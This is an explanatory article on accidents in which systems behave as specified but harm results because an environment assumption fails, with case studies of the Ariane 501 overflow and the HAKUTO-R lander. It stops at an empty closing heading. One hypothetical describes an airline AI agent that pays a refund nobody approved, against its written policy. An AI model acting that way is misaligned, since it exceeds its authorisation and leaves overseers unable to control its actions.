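# Harms from systems that behave exactly as specified in a changed environment

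## How a system can meet its specification and still cause harm

Some accidents happen even though nothing has broken. The system does what its makers required, but something they assumed about the world is false, and people are hurt or property is damaged. Safety engineers have studied such accidents for decades, at first mainly in aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants. More recent cases involve robotaxis, chat models and software agents that carry out tasks for users.

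The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2020), in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, explains the point with the example of a gun. If someone fires it in an empty desert, aiming away from their own body, the gun is both reliable and safe because nobody else is near. If the same person fires it the same way in a crowded shopping mall, the gun is just as reliable, but the shot may kill someone because the surroundings have changed.

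Leveson calls a component reliable if it meets its requirements. Safety is a property of the whole system and its surroundings, including people, so inspecting a component alone cannot establish it. Leveson's *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* describes a US Federal Aviation Administration directive on an aircraft whose stall warning could come late if the stall began while the flaps were moving. Every component met its specification, and the delay came from how the components interacted.

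In a 2020 column, Leveson attributed nearly all software-related accidents to unsafe requirements. None of the hundreds Leveson had seen in forty years involved programmers wrongly implementing requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is one investigator's count, not a measured rate. "Unsafe requirements" also covers several different mistakes, and distinguishing them requires a few formal terms.

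### Requirement, specification and world

In the 1990s two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, worked out an account of what a requirement is. They placed it wholly outside the computer: when it comes to requirements, in Zave's summary, the environment "is the only thing". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three descriptions:

- The requirement, R, is a condition in the world that the customer wants the machine to bring about.
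- The environment assumptions, W for "world" (Jackson's own letter is E), are statements about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does.
- The specification, S, is what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, in terms only of signals it can sense and switches it can set.

The design is sound if

W, S ⊢ R

which reads: from W and S together, R follows. Jackson stresses that an engineer must be able to deduce R from these two with no further knowledge of the environment. Any fact on which the argument leans therefore belongs in W, including the facts that nobody wrote down.

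In Jackson's example, a rising lift car must stop level with the chosen floor, say to within half an inch. The controller can't read the car's position directly. It has only a sensor at each floor and a switch for the motor. The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor goes off. Because of these two properties, the specification can simply require the controller to cut the motor when the sensor comes on. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, rises 8 more inches, and stops 0.25 inch below the floor, which meets the requirement.

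Suppose the building's owner installs a faster motor but doesn't change the controller. The car now travels 12 inches after the motor goes off. The controller cuts the motor exactly when S requires, but the car stops at −8.25 + 12 = 3.75 inches above the floor, and a passenger trips on the way out. The controller has satisfied S, but R fails because the statement about 8 inches in W is no longer true.

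A false assumption does not always do harm. With half an inch of tolerance either way, any stopping distance from 7.75 to 8.75 inches still satisfies R, so a careful designer would write that range into W instead of a single figure. A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which its environment assumptions hold. For stopping distance, the lift's envelope is this range, and a lift that needs 12 inches to stop is outside it.

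In *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, Kang uses Δ for the gap between the assumed world and the actual one, here 4 extra inches of travel. The engineer must then find a revised specification S′ from which the requirement R still follows. Sometimes none exists. The sensor comes on 8.25 inches below the floor, too late for a car that needs 12, so no program that waits for that signal will stop the car level at the first attempt, and someone has to move the sensor. Jackson calls such work environment engineering and places it outside software development.

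The assumptions can be about people as well as motors. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes a security system that unlocks a door for anyone who types a valid password. The requirement is to admit only authorised people, and the specification satisfies it only if those people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may be true in an office, but in a care home for the elderly, where residents forget their passwords and so share them, the same software lets in unauthorised people while still meeting its specification.

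In both the lift and the care home cases, the system meets its specification but causes harm because an assumption about its environment is false.

### A test for membership, and four neighbouring categories

Three questions decide whether an accident belongs in this category.

1. Did the system depart from its specification? If it did, the accident belongs elsewhere.
2. Would the same behaviour have been acceptable in the environment that the makers assumed? If not, the specification was bad whatever the world was like.
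3. Which assumption was false? The answer has to be a statement that somebody could have checked, such as "the car rises 8 inches after the motor goes off". "Conditions were unusual" will not do.

Four other kinds of accident lie close by.

- In a malfunction, a component stops doing what it did before. One example in Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails* is a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a memory chip.
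- A system exploits a loophole when it satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not want. Imagine a lift controller, trained to shorten the time for which call buttons stay lit, that learns to switch off the lights without sending a car.
- In misuse, a person turns a working system to a harmful end, as when a swindler has a chat model write letters to pensioners.
- In an attack, an adversary makes an assumption false on purpose. Kang's example is OAuth, a protocol through which a user authorises one website to act on another. Many implementations rest on the assumption that the user's browser shares a secret token only with trusted parties, and a forged request from a hostile site can break it.

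Question 1 rules out the malfunction. Question 2 rules out the loophole, since a controller that only darkens its buttons would be useless even in the building its makers had in mind. Misuse and attack are harder to rule out, because the makers may well have assumed honest users, and then all three answers are the same as for the lift. These cases differ from the lift in intent. An adversary looks for the assumption whose failure does the most damage, and tries another when a defender protects against the first, while a change such as a faster motor involves no such search. The distinction is partly a convention, and ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without a fault, also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee.

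*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, a 2026 study of the packaged instructions ("skills") that agents load for particular kinds of task, attributes 13 of its confirmed functional failures, or 10.4 per cent, to a mismatch between environments. In eight of the 13, the skill indirectly led the agent to change installed versions, the working directory or similar state, and the agent then checked its work under conditions that differed from the evaluator's. The percentage covers only failures that skills induced, so it is not a rate for agents in general. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether a platform's routine restarts, replacements and shutdowns violate the requirements of agents that are otherwise executing correctly.

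### What "as specified" means for a trained model

The lift has one specification, and anyone can check the controller's behaviour against it. For a model that learned its behaviour from data, at least three things could count as the specification.

The developer's written policy is the nearest thing to a classical specification, and for agents that act through software tools it can be quite exact. *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning and enforcing safe agent behaviour, expresses rules as logical formulas over the sequence of an agent's tool calls. In slightly simplified notation, one of them is

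∀c₁ : Cancel(x). ∃c₂ : Get(x′). c₂ ≺ c₁ ∧ x = x′

The formula requires that every call to cancel a reservation come after a call that looks up the same reservation. Each task also has a separate condition on the final state of the world, such as the correct refund having been sent. S and R are distinct here too, and W has to connect them. The formula doesn't limit how much earlier the lookup can happen, so it implicitly assumes that the reservation does not change between the two calls. If the customer changes the booking in that time, the agent can follow the rule and still cancel a trip that the customer now wants to keep.

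Training produces a range of behaviours, and the written policy may describe only most of that range. *4D-ARE* (2026) points out that established methods for writing requirements assume agents that behave consistently and exist as code, whereas language-model agents are probabilistic and developers configure them through prompts. Such an agent may therefore treat the same request differently on different occasions.

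A developer can also point to the behaviour it accepted in testing. According to *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents assume a stable, well-specified environment and a clear signal of success, conditions that often don't hold in real use. Passing a test therefore shows little about how an agent will behave outside the test conditions. The test itself may also be faulty. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) advises developers to validate the assessment procedure along with the agent, because the test environment, case generator, run record and pass/fail rule all affect the result.

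A system's written policy, training and tests can imply different specifications. Suppose an airline's written policy requires its agent to get a person's approval for every refund, but training on customer ratings has taught the agent to pay quickly when a customer is upset. The tests included only calm customers, and the agent always asked for approval. After release, it gives an upset customer a refund that nobody approved. The agent has violated the written policy but done what it learned in training. The tests don't settle whether it met its specification, because they didn't cover upset customers, though the developer could argue that it released the same agent it had accepted after testing.

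The safest practice is to say that a trained model behaved as specified only when the developer wrote the behaviour down, trained for it and accepted it in testing. If these three conflict, question 1 has more than one answer, and an account of the accident should give all of them. A developer that chooses its interpretation of the specification after the accident can often find one that blames the model or the environment, whichever suits the developer.

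### Is every software accident a specification error?

A sceptic may object that this category explains nothing because it includes every software accident. Computers follow their instructions, so every accident shows that the instructions were wrong. Entropic Thoughts argues well for the premise that software does what it is told. A failure is an event, such as a fan blade snapping, while a design error is present from the start. The essay reviews famous software disasters, including the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses, and Heartbleed, a security flaw in a widely used encryption library. In each, the program did exactly what its code specified.

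A system can do exactly what its code says and still violate its specification. The Therac-25 enabled its high-power beam when an operator typed fast, and an encryption library handed out the contents of a server's memory, but nobody required either behavior. Both systems departed from what their makers wanted, so question 1 excludes them.

The complaint is stronger against the accidents that remain, because one can always redescribe a false assumption as a clause missing from the specification. In one of Leveson's examples, an F-16's computer raised the landing gear on a test pilot's command while the aircraft was on the runway. Either the designers wrongly assumed that pilots give this command only in the air, or they left out a check for weight on the wheels. Both descriptions are accurate, and the accident gives no reason to prefer one. Jackson concedes the general point and classes failures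 of this kind as requirements engineering errors.

Calling a failure a "specification error" does little to show what anyone should have done differently. Easterbrook divides the checking of a system into four parts: whether the program satisfies the specification, whether the specification satisfies the requirements if the assumptions hold, whether the analysts found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found all the relevant facts about the environment. Different people can do these checks. A programmer can compare the code with the specification, but it takes someone who knows care homes to say whether residents keep their passwords to themselves.

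Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the most likely cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The sensors in the lander's legs characteristically gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not describe it and the software's designers did not allow for it. The flight software apparently treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres up, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second. The case does not fit the category cleanly, because the software also had a general requirement to guard against premature touchdown signals. The next project can learn which two groups have to talk from the fact that knowledge about the leg sensors never reached the software requirements, which is more useful than concluding only that the specification was wrong.

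The sceptic's description is even less accurate when the environment changes over time. An assumption may be true when the analysts check it and false two years later. This change, whether gradual or sudden, is called drift. The system can cause drift itself, and Jackson notes that a new system's effects on traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. Better work on the specification at the outset might not have caught the change, but someone monitoring the environment afterwards could have.

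### Three places to stop the harm

Designers can write a specification that relies on fewer assumptions about the environment. A lift controller that measures its own stopping distance and corrects for it no longer depends on the figure of 8 inches. Kang points out that such robustness adds cost and complexity, and no practical system withstands every deviation, so designers have to choose which ones to handle. An autonomous car should cope with extreme weather, but Kang suggests it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with someone deliberately trying to crash another vehicle into it.

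Environment monitoring means measuring, while the system runs, whether its assumptions still hold. Leveson recommends using the assumptions from the original hazard analysis as preconditions for operation and as quantities to track. In the lift, the sensor can reveal the effect of the faster motor, because it is still on when the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor but off when the car stops 3.75 inches above. One bad stop is enough to show that something in W is false, and the controller can then switch to a fallback, which is whatever a system does once its monitoring indicates that it is out of envelope. Here it might keep the doors shut and call an engineer. Kang's proposed monitor has a specific response for each deviation that the designers foresaw and a more drastic one, such as an orderly shutdown, for anything else. Monitoring requires a signal that the system can measure,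 which the lock in the care home lacks because it receives the same keystrokes whoever types them.

A monitor does not have to treat every violation of an assumption as total. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes contracts for language-model agents in which a guarantee weakens at most in proportion to the violation of an assumption, up to a set tolerance. According to the paper, nobody can yet automatically infer from observed violations how far to relax an assumption, or update the contracts in a principled way as assumptions change. It is also easier to see how this would work for an assumption about inches of travel than for one about the meaning of a customer's request.

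Operational controls are the limits, permissions, staffing, backups and shutdown procedures that people apply around a running system. A building's owner, for instance, might bar passengers from an elevator after any motor change until an engineer has tested a stop at every floor. In *Machine Learning in Production*, Christian Kästner assumes that learned models will always make mistakes and looks for designs in which several things must go wrong together before anyone gets hurt. On a driverless train, for example, a camera watches for people in the doorway, pressure sensors back it up, and the door does not close if the software that reads the sensors stops responding.

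Duplication alone is weak protection against a false assumption. A second pressure sensor helps when the first one breaks, but if both need more force than a child's hand exerts, neither will detect the hand. Similarly, the main and backup guidance computers of the rocket Ariane 501 both shut down over the same unexpected value. Pairing a pressure sensor with a camera gives better protection because the two rely on different assumptions.

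Someone also needs to be responsible for each of these defences. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* recommends a design record that lists, for each property a developer wants, the assumptions behind it and the control point responsible for it. Leveson's spacecraft study describes a 1999 launch without such an arrangement. While a Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage was on the pad, its software reported a roll rate of zero, although it should have registered the Earth's rotation. An engineer had entered a constant incorrectly, so the fault was a departure from specification rather than a false assumption about the world. But the zero reading was available on launch day, nobody was responsible for checking it, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit.

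## Ariane 501: software reused on a faster rocket

Three years before the Titan launch, Europe lost its new Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance units had followed their specification exactly. The rocket lifted off on its first flight, number 501, from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the ignition sequence started. The breakup destroyed four Cluster research satellites, which the journalist Furniss valued at more than $500 million.

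The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent board led by Jacques-Louis Lions, which reported within seven weeks. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) sets out the chain of events, and most later disputes about the cause start from its account.

### From lift-off to break-up

An inertial reference unit measured Ariane 5's attitude and movement using laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. It sent the results to the rocket's main computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles to steer. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software. One was active while the other ran alongside as a backup, which the main computer would switch to if the active unit failed.

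Before lift-off, each unit has to align itself by finding the direction of gravity and then finding north from the Earth's rotation. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still in a known place. On Ariane 5 it continued for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode, which happened 3 seconds before the command to ignite the main engine. Lift-off came about 7 seconds after that command, so the alignment program ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight, when its results were meaningless.

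One of those results, the horizontal bias (BH), indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. At 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, BH in the backup unit became too large for the space the program had reserved for it, and the unit's processor stopped. The active unit's processor stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

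Searchers recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators read the details of the error from the units' memory. Simulations using the actual flight trajectory reproduced the failure.

### Why the number no longer fitted

The program calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different patterns. Half of them stand for negative numbers, so the integer can hold anything from

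−2¹⁵ = −32,768 to 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767.

A 64-bit floating-point number can be far larger than a 16-bit signed integer, so the program could convert 30,000 but not 40,000. When it tried to convert a value that was too large, it raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an operation.

Whether BH stays within range depends on how the rocket flies. Ariane 5 accelerated harder than Ariane 4 and followed a different early path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times faster. For a rough comparison, suppose that BH is zero at lift-off and grows steadily with horizontal velocity. On Ariane 5 it reached the limit of 32,767 after about 30 seconds, a rate of about 1,092 a second. At a fifth of that rate, it would reach only about 8,700 on Ariane 4 by the time alignment ended at 40 seconds. These are not flight values, and the real growth was surely less regular, but they show how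 the same program could have a wide margin on Ariane 4 and overflow on Ariane 5 ten seconds before alignment was due to end.

The assumption about the environment was therefore that BH would fit into 16 bits for as long as the alignment program ran. It held on Ariane 4 but failed half a minute into the first flight of Ariane 5.

### What the units did about the error

The units detected the overflow at once and responded as their specification required for any exception. They reported the failure to the rest of the rocket, saved the circumstances in permanent memory, and shut down their processors. The saved record later helped the investigators, but the shutdown left the rocket without guidance, because a unit cannot work out its attitude again after stopping in flight.

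Shutting down is reasonable if an exception means a component has broken. The Inquiry Board traced the rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. If each unit breaks by chance on one flight in a thousand, independently of the other, both will break on one flight in a million, so it makes sense to shut down a broken unit and let the working one take over. But both units ran the same program on nearly the same measurements, so once one had overflowed, the other was almost certain to do the same, and the rule shut down both even though their hardware was working.

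Adding more identical units would not have helped. Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French institute INRIA, argues in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that identical units will fail together whenever the fault lies in their shared design. A vote among three units can override one wrong answer, but it cannot work if all three stop. Le Lann would accept identical backups only with a proof that the design contains no such fault; otherwise, the backups have to differ. Le Lann also argues that the main computer should not have accepted error messages as flight data, but concedes that fixing this would not have saved flight 501, because neither unit was supplying attitude data by then.

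The overflow check in effect monitored the environment, although nobody had designed it to. It detected that the rocket was outside the range of conditions the alignment program was built for. But the fallback rested on another false assumption, that any exception would be caused by a hardware fault, so an error in a calculation that no longer mattered ended the flight.

### The decisions behind the failure

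The engineers knew that conversions could overflow. They had examined every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. To keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, they protected only four of them. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those three in range.

*Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) defends that analysis as correct for Ariane 4. *Ariane 5* (Nuseibeh, 1997) also describes the decision as sound until the requirements changed, and blames the project for never reviewing it. The Inquiry Board was more critical, finding that the designers had not fully understood which values BH could take after lift-off, even though Ariane 4's trajectory did keep it within the limit. The source code contained no direct justification for leaving BH unprotected,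 and the mass of other documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers.

Checking the assumption for Ariane 5 required the new rocket's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements and specification. The Board gives no reason for this decision, which Leveson calls very strange. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, infers that the partners thought the two rockets' flight profiles were not significantly different. The supplier rigorously tested the unit in environmental conditions beyond those it expected on Ariane 5, but did not test how it would behave during an Ariane 5 flight.

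On Ariane 4, the alignment continued after lift-off so that controllers could restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need it, but the partners kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The Board presumed that they did not want to change a program that worked. Leveson accepts that changing software often introduces errors, but argues that reused software needs a fresh safety analysis for its new environment.

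The requirement may have been out of date even on Ariane 4. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005) discusses a paper by Board member Colin O'Halloran. The Board's best guess was that the process that overflowed was meant for an older unit with mechanical gyroscopes. Engineers later rebuilt the unit around laser gyroscopes and wrote new code, but carried over the old requirement. Ladkin concludes that this was not software reuse. That is fair for the change from mechanical to laser gyroscopes. However, the Ariane 5 unit's software was practically the same as that of the laser unit then flying on Ariane 4, so the Ariane 5 programme reused both the old requirement and the newer code written to meet it.

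Full simulations of the flight could still have caught the error. The project had planned to include the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. The engineers considered the units already qualified, and the artificial signals were too imprecise for checking navigation accuracy. The engineers also could not make real units fail on demand, and the simulator worked in 6-millisecond steps while the units worked in 1-millisecond steps. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project should have given up some accuracy to test the whole system together. According to Furniss, the manager of the Cluster project said that management had refused to approve a system test when it chose the Ariane 4 equipment.

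### A software error or a missing requirement?

The Inquiry Board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software" of the inertial reference system. Le Lann argues instead that the software engineers made no error that contributed to the loss, and that the faults lay in capturing the requirements of Ariane 5 and its environment and in designing and sizing the computing system to meet them.

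A programmer can decide how large a purely internal variable may become, but the range of BH depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, so someone who knows the rocket has to supply it. Le Lann argues that if the same conversion had been built into a chip with the same 16 bits of storage, the flight would have failed in the same way, and the Board would presumably have reported a hardware design error. Proving every module correct against its specification would not have prevented the failure either, because the specifications lacked the necessary facts.

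Le Lann's later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, reduces the failure to one cause: nobody captured the fact that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off. Only an engineer familiar with the new rocket could have known this. The title refers to an imaginary rocket, halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, that would have needed this alignment.

The failure had more than one cause. Turning off the alignment would have prevented this overflow, but so would protecting the conversion. Turning off the alignment would also have left in place the rule that any exception shuts down a unit. Ladkin (1998) argues that accidents usually have many necessary causes and that removing any one of them prevents the accident. Ladkin still agrees that this was a requirements error rather than a programming error.

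The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. The Board itself wrote that the supplier was only following the specification it had received, and that the test was missing mainly because that specification left out the trajectory. Blaming the software or the requirements affects who has to act. The supplier should inspect the code and add checks if the software was at fault, but if the requirements were, the organisation responsible for the whole rocket must tell the supplier how the unit will fly. Le Lann has the better case, since a supplier cannot check a program against a trajectory that its customers have agreed to leave out.

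Le Lann's own remedy is less certain to work. It would require engineers to prove, before building anything, that the design meets the captured requirements. But the proof would depend on the figures supplied, and partners who saw no need for the Ariane 5 trajectory might have supplied figures from Ariane 4. Le Lann replies that the method would have made someone ask a flight engineer for the range of BH on Ariane 5, but asking that would have been useful even without a proof.

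### Declared limits, best-effort data and realistic tests

The unit's specification did not mention the operating limits that followed from the way its makers had built it. The Inquiry Board wanted such a declaration to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. Jézéquel and Meyer make a similar proposal for every reusable piece of software. Each should carry a precondition, a statement of what its input must satisfy, which in this case would be

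horizontal_bias ≤ Maximum_bias.

They think this would probably have prevented the accident, because competent reviewers would have checked every use of the program against it.

Garlington, who wrote flight-control software for a living, doubts this. The sample precondition has no lower bound, and it applies to a number that is already an integer, so the program would have failed before reaching it. More seriously, the supplier's reviewers had no Ariane 5 flight profile to compare with the limit, and the prime contractor, which had the profile, had helped decide to leave it out. Even a correct limit can be hard to interpret. In an invented example, Garlington scales the bias so that a value of 25 becomes 32,767 in the computer. A reviewer who sees only the larger number cannot tell which flights are safe.

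A device's declared limit is useful when someone compares it with the device's declared use. The Board recommended making restrictions on equipment explicit and putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised that equipment makers would describe how their devices behave both normally and when they fail, and that system engineers would describe how the devices will be used in flight. De Dalmau and Gigou's *Ariane-5* describes a plan of more than 40 actions, including a register of the flight limits of all onboard software. The plan also made the industrial architect, the company in charge of the overall system, responsible for how the software worked within the rocket. These changes fit Le Lann's diagnosis at least as well as the Board's.

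The Board also recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, and ESA committed to removing the processor shutdown. Continuing to send data would probably have worked on flight 501, because the error arose in a function that the rocket no longer needed. The Board also recommended confining an exception to the task in which it occurs, where technically feasible. The unit could then have abandoned the alignment and kept reporting its attitude. Continuing is not always safer than stopping, because a best estimate can be wrong. For example, the software of the lunar lander HAKUTO-R rejected a correct altitude reading. Designers therefore need rules for choosing a fallback.

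Testing the unit on Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have required less foresight than finding the problem in review, because the tester would not have needed to suspect BH. The supplier could have put the unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and fed it accelerometer signals calculated from the predicted flight. The Board concluded that this would have exposed the failure. Jézéquel and Meyer are right that testing cannot prove the absence of errors, but this error needed no rare combination of events, so one simulated run of a normal flight would have revealed it.

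## HAKUTO-R: a lunar lander that rejected a correct altitude reading

A simulated flight can expose a false assumption only if it follows the route the real craft will take. The Tokyo company ispace ran numerous simulated landings before its first attempt to land on the Moon, in April 2023. But it had tested extensively for one site and then sent the lander to another. The uncrewed lander, HAKUTO-R Mission 1, ran out of fuel high above the surface and crashed.

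### The descent

According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km at 00:40 Japan time on 26 April and was due to land at about 1:43. Its computer calculated its expected altitude from motion sensed by an inertial measurement unit, while a laser rangefinder measured its distance to the ground. SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing that the two altitudes agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km. The laser reading then correctly rose by 3 km.

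The computer treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on. It completed the braking sequence using only the calculated altitude and slowed the lander to less than 1 metre per second. The calculated altitude was then zero, but the lander was about 5 km up. The lander kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell and hit the Moon at more than 100 metres per second. That speed is plausible, since a fall of 5 km in lunar gravity ends at √(2 × 1.62 × 5,000) ≈ 127 metres per second.

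The cliff accounts for only 3 km of the 5 km altitude error, and ispace's statement does not explain the rest. Some of it may have come from the inertial estimate, which accumulates error when no other sensor corrects it.

### How the rule keeps an error in place

The filter that discarded the laser readings applied a simple rule. If y is the measured altitude, ŷ the predicted one and T a set tolerance, then

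reject y if |y − ŷ| > T.

Tests like this are standard in spacecraft. *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), calls them essential for the extended Kalman filter, a common algorithm that predicts a craft's position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The algorithm relies on approximations that hold only for small corrections, so a very large one can corrupt the estimate even if the sensor is working. ispace used its test to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder broke and reported a wrong altitude.

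An example with invented numbers shows what happens after the computer rejects a correct reading. Suppose the tolerance is 1 km, and the computer moves its estimate halfway towards each reading it accepts.

| Moment | Predicted altitude | Laser reading | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rim | 9.0 km | 9.2 km | 0.2 km | Accept; estimate becomes 9.1 km |
| 1 km lower, past the rim | 8.1 km | 11.2 km | 3.1 km | Reject |
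| 4 km lower still | 4.1 km | 7.2 km | 3.1 km | Reject |
| Predicted touchdown | 0.0 km | 3.1 km | 3.1 km | Reject |

Both altitudes fall by the same amount as the lander descends, so the difference stays at 3.1 km. Only the laser readings could reduce it, but the rule in this example discards them whenever the difference is more than 1 km. If the difference were less than 1 km, each reading would halve it.

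The same filter would have worked on a gentler slope. If the ground had dropped the same 3 km in six steps of 0.5 km, one between each pair of readings, the differences would have been 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 km and so on, always below 1 km, and the filter would have accepted every reading. The environment assumption was therefore that nowhere on the approach would the ground drop far enough between readings for the difference to exceed the tolerance.

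Carpenter and D'Souza describe a test whose tolerance is not fixed. For a single altitude reading, it compares

(y − ŷ)² / (P + R)

with a threshold, where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the sensor's noise. A threshold of 9 means that the filter rejects anything more than three standard deviations out. P should grow while the filter is rejecting data, because the prediction is becoming less certain. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 km at the rim and grows by 0.2 km a minute, and ignore the sensor noise. The tolerance is 0.6 km at first, but after five minutes it is 3.6 km, and the filter accepts the laser again.

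This works only if the filter estimates its own uncertainty accurately. The handbook warns that this estimate can become too small, causing the filter to reject good measurements, and suggests a way to reset the uncertainty without changing the position estimate. A reset would not help if the software had marked the rangefinder as broken for the rest of the flight. Mehta presumes in *Moon Monday #129* that it had, but ispace's account is consistent with either explanation.

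### From a plain to a crater

ispace originally planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a basalt plain with few craters. Mehta dates that choice to two months before the critical design review of February 2021, the point at which engineers commit to a detailed design. The company later switched to Atlas crater, which is 87 km wide. Mehta puts the switch about a month before the launch in December 2022, while Pultarova (2023), in *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*, puts it several months before. Either way it came long after the review. ispace (2022) announced Atlas as the primary site on 17 November, 24 days before launch, and kept Lacus Somniorum as an alternative.

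Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company moved the landing site to get the most benefit for itself and its payload customers. The announcement mentioned hours of sunlight, radio visibility from Earth and the customers' requirements. These criteria mostly concern the landing site itself, but the cliff was on the way there. A site can therefore meet all of them even if the path to it violates an assumption in the software.

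ispace concluded that the change had affected its test plan and that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. According to Mehta, those simulations used real terrain data, so engineers could have found the rim before launch. The Moon itself had not changed. As with Ariane 501, people took a design to conditions for which nobody had checked it.

ispace's statement says that the software "did not perform as expected", which sounds like a malfunction. But Ujiie described the rejection of suspect readings as a deliberate choice, made to protect the lander from a sensor failure. The software did what its designers had specified, and over a plain it would have been right to distrust a sudden jump of 3 km. This makes Mission 1 a clear case of correct execution in an unmodeled context.

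### A broken sensor or a changed world

A computer predicts a laser reading from the lander's height and the height of the ground below it. A large mismatch between the predicted and actual readings can therefore mean that the sensor is faulty, the estimate of the lander's height is wrong, or the ground is not where the designers assumed, but HAKUTO-R's design allowed only for a faulty sensor.

Accepting every reading would also have been unsafe. If a broken rangefinder reports too high an altitude, a lander that relies on it brakes too late and hits the ground at speed. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity had a similar problem on its sixth flight, in May 2021. NASA traced it to a glitch that lost one navigation image and gave every later image the wrong timestamp. The navigation algorithm kept using the images, so it kept correcting for errors that did not exist.

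Designers can do better by giving the computer more evidence, most simply a terrain map if the cliff is known. In the example above, a map would raise the predicted reading just past the rim from 8.1 to 11.1 km, and the filter would accept the laser's 11.2 km. The lander must also know its horizontal position fairly well, because if it reaches the rim earlier than predicted, the filter will again treat the jump as a fault. The tolerance therefore has to be wider near cliffs.

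A camera that recognises craters can provide a second altitude estimate, but if its software starts from the altitude the computer has already calculated, that estimate may contain the same error it is supposed to catch.

A disagreement that persists over time is weaker evidence that the sensor is working. A momentary glitch disappears at the next reading, a stuck sensor repeats the same number, and a noisy sensor gives scattered readings. The laser readings in the example instead stay 3.1 km above the prediction and fall by exactly as much as the lander descends. That should make a designer doubt that the sensor is broken, though a sensor with a constant error of 3.1 km would produce the same pattern.

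The lander also had evidence that did not depend on the rangefinder. A craft at zero altitude sinking at nearly 1 metre per second should touch the ground almost at once, so a minute without contact would have shown that the calculated altitude was wrong. By then it may have been too late to land safely, since descending 5 km at that speed takes about 83 minutes, and a faster descent would have needed fuel to brake again.

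People can sometimes supply the missing judgement. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends a command that lets operators override an automatic rejection test. The handbook's version has three settings for each type of measurement, which are "accept" (apply the test), "inhibit" (always reject the reading) and "force" (always use it). The lander stayed in contact until it crashed, so an operator with a "force" command might have saved it. But the operator would have had to notice the disagreement and recognise the crater rim as its cause during a descent of about an hour. Such a command is much more useful if the team has rehearsed the decision to use it.

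### Responsibility between ispace and Draper

Draper, a US non-profit engineering company, developed the landing software, but Ujiie said that ispace accepted the blame because the failure came from requirements it had given Draper. In its written statement, ispace also said that, as mission operator, it kept overall responsibility for managing the programme.

ispace had a commercial reason to be generous, since its US subsidiary was then working for Draper on a NASA lunar mission, under a contract that ispace (2026) reported Draper and NASA had agreed to end. Still, companies seldom gain by blaming themselves, and the facts support this admission. ispace chose the new site after the design review, so it was the party that knew the old assumptions needed checking. Draper could have made that check easier by stating the filter's tolerance as a limit on terrain, such as the largest drop it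 could handle between readings. The public accounts do not establish whether it did.

For its second mission, ispace changed the software and widened its simulations. Ujiie also said the team had carefully selected the approach to the landing site, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*.

### Why the second lander crashed

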